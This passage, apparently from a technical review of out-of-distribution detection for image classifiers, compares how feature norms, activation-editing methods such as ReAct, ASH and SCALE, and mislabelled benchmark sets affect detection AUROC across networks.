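The detector from the same paper, called Neural Collapse Inspired (NCI), keeps direction and length in separate terms. If p is the predicted class, **w**_p its row of weights and **μ** the average of all training features, the score is

‖**w**_p‖ × cos(**w**_p, **a** − **μ**) + α‖**a**‖₁.

The first term of NCI measures the feature's direction, and the second rewards its length, weighted by α. Like the first term, the nearest-neighbour detector does not reward length by itself. The following AUROCs are for OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

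| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm alone | 68.8% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| NCI, direction only | 66.8% | 80.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| NCI, direction and norm | 73.9% | 83.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 96.5% | 87.0% |
| Nearest neighbour and norm | 64.3% | 81.8% | 92.8% | 97.9% | 90.2% |

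Adding the norm improved both detectors on all five datasets, so in this network the norm contains information that the feature's direction lacks. The nearest-neighbour gain may be slightly overstated, because the table uses whichever α gave the best result.

On iNaturalist, adding the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm gave 94.0%, and adding the largest activation gave no improvement. This fits the finding behind ReAct that OOD images produce a few extreme activations in this kind of network. Such activations raise the L2 norm, and especially the largest activation, which makes the OOD vectors look more like in-distribution ones. But the experiments used the same few values of α for every norm, and these may have been too small for the largest activation to have any effect.

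The norm helped less on other networks. It made no difference on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It raised the average AUROC from 78.9% to 81.0% on a SwinV2 that was less accurate than the one discussed above. On a ViT-B/16, it lowered the average FPR95 by about a point but raised the FPR95 on NINCO from 30.7% to 33.8%.

### Why length helps one score and harms another

The results look contradictory only if length is either informative or not. A norm score and a distance can use the same information in opposite ways. The ordinary squared distance between a feature vector **a** and a class mean **μ**_c at an angle θ is

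‖**a** − **μ**_c‖² = ‖**a**‖² + ‖**μ**_c‖² − 2‖**a**‖‖**μ**_c‖ cos θ.

If two OOD images have features at 60 degrees to a class mean of length 10, a feature of length 15 has a squared distance of 175 from the mean, and one of length 5 has a squared distance of 75. The shorter feature is therefore more familiar by distance but less familiar by norm. Short OOD features help a norm score and can harm a distance score, while long ones do the reverse, which is why doubling the OOD features made the raw Mahalanobis detector perfect on NINCO.

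Including feature length in a distance does no harm if length varies little among ID images. Suppose the four shorter images of each class in the earlier example had a length of 1.9 and the longer one a length of 2.1. The squared distance of the short OOD image (1, 1) would then be about 589, while those of the training images would still be 0.5 and 8, so even the raw detector would reject it. The augreg ViTs are close to this situation.

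The choice therefore depends on the training and the score. A network trained with LogitNorm or T2FNorm, whose loss removes length, often produces much longer feature vectors for ID images than for OOD images, so its detector should score the unnormalised features. For a Mahalanobis or density score on an ordinary pretrained model, normalising is usually better unless the ID norms already vary little. When length separates ID from OOD images, adding it as a separate term, as NCI does, keeps it from conflicting with distance.

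Without OOD data, an operator can partly test whether to ignore the norm. If the Mahalanobis distance of held-out ID images rises with their feature norm, length is distorting the distance. Checking whether unfamiliar images have short feature vectors requires OOD images, and random noise is a poor substitute. Noise often produces small norms even in models where NINCO images produce large ones, so it can make a norm term look more useful than it is. NCI uses random noise to choose α, which may be why its norm term made detection of NINCO images worse on the ViT.

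## Do the gains carry over to other datasets and architectures?

The feature norm helps detection in some networks and hurts it in others, and so do methods that edit activations. Guglielmo and Masana compared several of these methods on eight combinations of dataset and network, always with the energy score. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the OpenOOD test sets. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are newer convolutional networks than ResNet.

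| ID dataset and network | Energy score | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | SCALE | Ranked Activation Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
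| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 84.3% | 43.3% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 77.9% | 57.8% | 32.6% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 80.9% | 58.1% | 26.9% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 75.5% | 22.7% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

Only Ranked Activation Shift, which gives every image the same set of activation values, beat the plain energy score in all eight cases. ReAct beat it in seven, SCALE in four, ASH-S in three and DICE in one. SCALE's largest gain, 6.4 points, was on the ResNet-50, the network that most researchers use to develop such methods.

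Guglielmo and Masana write that their method beat every other method in all but one case. That is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where ASH-S and SCALE were also ahead on ImageNet-200 and ReAct was slightly ahead on EfficientNet-B0. In a separate comparison, the better version of AdaSCALE had an AUROC about one point higher than Ranked Activation Shift on all four of the newer networks.

The energy score is also a weak baseline on some of these networks. On the ViT-B/16, Ranked Activation Shift beat the maximum softmax probability, which reached 81.0%, by only half a point. The Mahalanobis detector, which edits no activations, reached 87.2%.

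### What does an AUROC below 50% mean?

ASH-S reached only 22.7% on the ViT-B/16, far below the 50% of random scoring, which means that the OOD image scored higher than the ID image in 77% of pairs. Reversing the score would give 77.3%, higher than the energy score's result, but the same reversal on the ResNet-50 would turn 89.7% into 10.3%. An operator would need OOD images to find out which direction is right.

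Guglielmo and Masana attribute the drop to the way negative activations affect the ratio that ASH-S and SCALE use. This cannot fully explain ASH's drop, because ASH-P does not use the ratio and still fell to 22.3% on ViT-B/16 and 16.9% on ConvNeXt-B.

Pruning itself is probably harmful in these networks because it ranks activations by signed value rather than magnitude. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, −1, −4) and a class has the weights (1, 0, 0, −1). The logit is 7, of which the −4 contributes 4. Pruning the lower half removes the −4, although it is the largest activation in magnitude, and leaves (3, 1, 0, 0) and a logit of 3. The large positive activations that remain may also favour OOD images, which have more extreme values in several of these networks.

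The low figures for ASH on ConvNeXt-T are uncertain. The main comparison has 31% to 33% for all three versions, but the paper's supplement lists 70.9% for "ASH" on the same network.

### Why does a method fail on a new network?

Negative activations are the best-tested cause. Kim and colleagues tested it directly by computing SCALE's ratio from absolute values on ViT-B/16, DeiT3-B and five other ImageNet networks with negative activations. The next table gives the average AUROCs.

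| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | SCALE | SCALE with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 72.8% | 51.2% | 81.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 81.5% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 66.6% | 50.8% | 80.9% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8% | 78.7% | 66.8% | 81.2% |

The change raised SCALE's AUROC by 14 to 30 points, so negative activations caused much of the failure. But even with the change, SCALE did worse than the maximum softmax probability on three of the five networks.

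Kim and colleagues therefore added a second signal, the share of the total size of the contributions to the predicted class that comes from negative ones. For the contributions (5, 2, −1, −2), this share is 3/10. It tended to be larger for OOD images, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' account of sign alignment. The method lowers the scaling ratio in proportion to this share. Its AUROC averaged 85.8% over ten ImageNet networks, compared with 81.0% for the maximum softmax probability. It also reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10, where SCALE had failed, but several simpler detectors beat it on CIFAR-100.

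The training recipe matters even when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either one alone.

ReAct, ASH and SCALE had their best or nearly best results with the basic training recipe, but SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks. Recipes with strong regularisation, such as MixUp (which blends pairs of training images), made the features sparser and increased the overlap between ID and OOD scores. Detection was therefore worse with sparser features here, although these recipes also changed other properties of the network.

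ReAct can fail badly too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, found that it raised the average AUROC from 71.1% to 82.9% on a ResNet-50d but lowered it from 76.4% to 49.1% on RepVGG, another convolutional network. The two networks differ in architecture and training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the difference.

The choice of layer made less difference in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. They applied Ranked Activation Shift to each layer of the ResNet-18s in turn, and another layer clearly beat the penultimate one only on CIFAR-10. Applying it to all blocks at once raised the AUROC from 82.1% to 83.5% on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 83.3% to 80.4% on ConvNeXt-T.

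The effect of the number of classes remains uncertain. With a ResNet-18, SCALE lowered the energy score's AUROC by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), but raised it by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 2.8 points on ImageNet-200 (200 classes). These datasets also differ in image size or in the number of images per class. Training one architecture on increasingly large subsets of the same set of classes would be a cleaner test.

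### How tuning can flatter a method

If researchers try ten percentiles or sparsity levels and report the best result on the test images, that result is partly due to luck, and someone deploying the detector without those images could not have known to choose that setting.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) illustrates the problem using ODIN, an older detector that slightly alters each image before scoring it. The best alteration size depended on the OOD dataset and the training images. When CIFAR-100 was the training dataset and house numbers were the OOD data, the best size for a network trained on all the training images worked poorly for one trained on a small share of them, and vice versa. With a bad choice of size, ODIN could do worse than the maximum softmax probability.

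In the eight-way comparison, Guglielmo and Masana tuned the competing methods on held-out OOD images, while their own method had nothing to tune. This should have favoured the competitors. But at least one of them, ASH-P, was not optimally tuned, although they describe the configurations as optimal. ASH-P scored 22.3% on the ViT-B/16. With a percentile close to zero, it would have removed almost nothing and nearly reproduced the energy score, giving about 72%. The search probably covered only high percentiles, which suit networks without negative activations.

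*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* instead used one fixed rule for each method. ASH-S, which kept the largest 35% of activations, had almost no average effect on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. ReAct made detection worse on average on these networks, but it moved some scores into the leading group on CIFAR-100 and a variant of it.

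Researchers can tune detectors without OOD images, but according to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), nobody had systematically evaluated the ways of doing so. Common substitutes for OOD images are random noise and adversarially altered ID images. These substitutes have their own settings, such as the strength of the alteration, so researchers still have to make a choice that affects the result.

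### Opposite effects within an average

Guglielmo and Masana's results for individual datasets show how much an average can hide. The table gives AUROCs for two of their ImageNet networks.

| OOD dataset | EfficientNet-B0, energy | EfficientNet-B0, ReAct | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 71.8% | 68.2% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| NINCO (near) | 75.1% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 76.0% |
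| iNaturalist (far) | 79.8% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Textures (far) | 77.3% | 93.5% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 79.9% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| Average | 76.8% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 83.8% |

DICE improved detection on plants and textures but worsened it on the other three datasets, so on average it seems to have almost no effect. The original test, in which DICE did much better, included plants and textures but neither near-OOD dataset.

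Even separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD images can hide opposite results on individual datasets. ReAct raised EfficientNet-B0's near-OOD average by 0.6 points, but the score fell by 3.5 points on SSB-hard and rose by 4.8 on NINCO. ELogitNorm also did better on NINCO and worse on SSB-hard.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

Part of this disagreement may come from errors in the test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet OOD datasets for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes.

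| OOD dataset | Images that contain an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to categories that overlap with ImageNet's, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures. A good detector should accept these images, but the benchmark counts accepting them as an error.

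Suppose a perfect detector treats the mislabelled images like any other ID images. It would rank every truly OOD image correctly and get half of the comparisons with mislabelled ones right. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would then be 58.4% + 41.6%/2 = 79.2%. On Textures, it would be 87.2%, or 90% for a version that omits four overlapping categories.

With the ResNet-50, SCALE reached 77.2% on SSB-hard, already close to this limit, and 97.6% on Textures, well above it. An AUROC above the limit means that the detector also gives low scores to many images with known objects, which raises its result on the benchmark. A method that gets better at recognising known objects may therefore score lower on SSB-hard, which could explain some of the opposite results on SSB-hard and NINCO.

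Removing the mislabelled images can also change how detectors compare. On a cleaned sample of Places, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector. The original test of ReAct used Places, so its results on that dataset warrant particular caution.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these errors. They checked every image themselves and removed any with a visible or possible ID object. Some of the 64 classes are very hard. Their best combination on average, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, accepted as ID 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

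Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes to be difficult and varied, so they are not a random sample of what a deployed system might encounter. ImageNet-OOD is a larger alternative, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. People also checked these images for known objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### When OOD images share a familiar background

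Even a clean test set can miss a common type of error. If most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, a network may learn to recognise the water and could then accept a picture of a boat as a waterbird.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained ResNet-18s to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and varied the share of birds that appeared on their usual background. One set of OOD images showed land or water scenes without birds, and the others showed unrelated scenes and house numbers. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score.

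| Birds on their usual background | Familiar backgrounds, no birds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

Detection got worse for both kinds of OOD image as the correlation grew. The results varied a lot across the four training runs, with standard deviations of about 12 points for the familiar backgrounds. These backgrounds were hard to detect even at 50% correlation, when they gave no clue to the type of bird, so the correlation explains only part of the difficulty.

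At 70%, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 0.8% on the unrelated images but 69.4% on the familiar backgrounds. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary far-OOD images and still fail on familiar backgrounds. Ming and colleagues did not test methods that edit activations or use the feature norm as a score. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a familiar background should also increase the norm, so a norm-based detector would probably have the same weakness.

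### Corrupted, medical and adversarial images

*DisCoPatch* (2025) treats corrupted images of known classes as OOD. It reports that ASH on a ResNet-50 separated them from clean ImageNet images with an AUROC of 79.2% for the mildest contrast change and 100.0% for the strongest. This sensitivity is a drawback in a full-spectrum test, where the detector should accept such images. In Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum test on ImageNet, ASH still beat the energy score, 76.3% to 66.7%, but both did much worse than on the standard test.

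The evidence from medical and satellite images is more limited. On a dataset of colon tissue, Yang and colleagues report AUROCs of 98.7% for ReAct and 97.5% for SCALE, slightly below the nearest-neighbour detector's 99.7%. In a harder test on another tissue dataset, ReAct reached 66.7%, SCALE 64.3% and the nearest-neighbour detector 57.0%. Results in that test varied by 5 to 9 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

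These studies concern image classification, so they give little guidance for text or object detection. They also provide little evidence about adversarial inputs. Krumpl and colleagues included adversarially trained networks but tested them on ordinary OOD images, not on attacks. An attacker with access to the network could try to alter an OOD image until its norm or energy score resembled that of an in-distribution image, and results on natural images do not show how well a detector would resist this.
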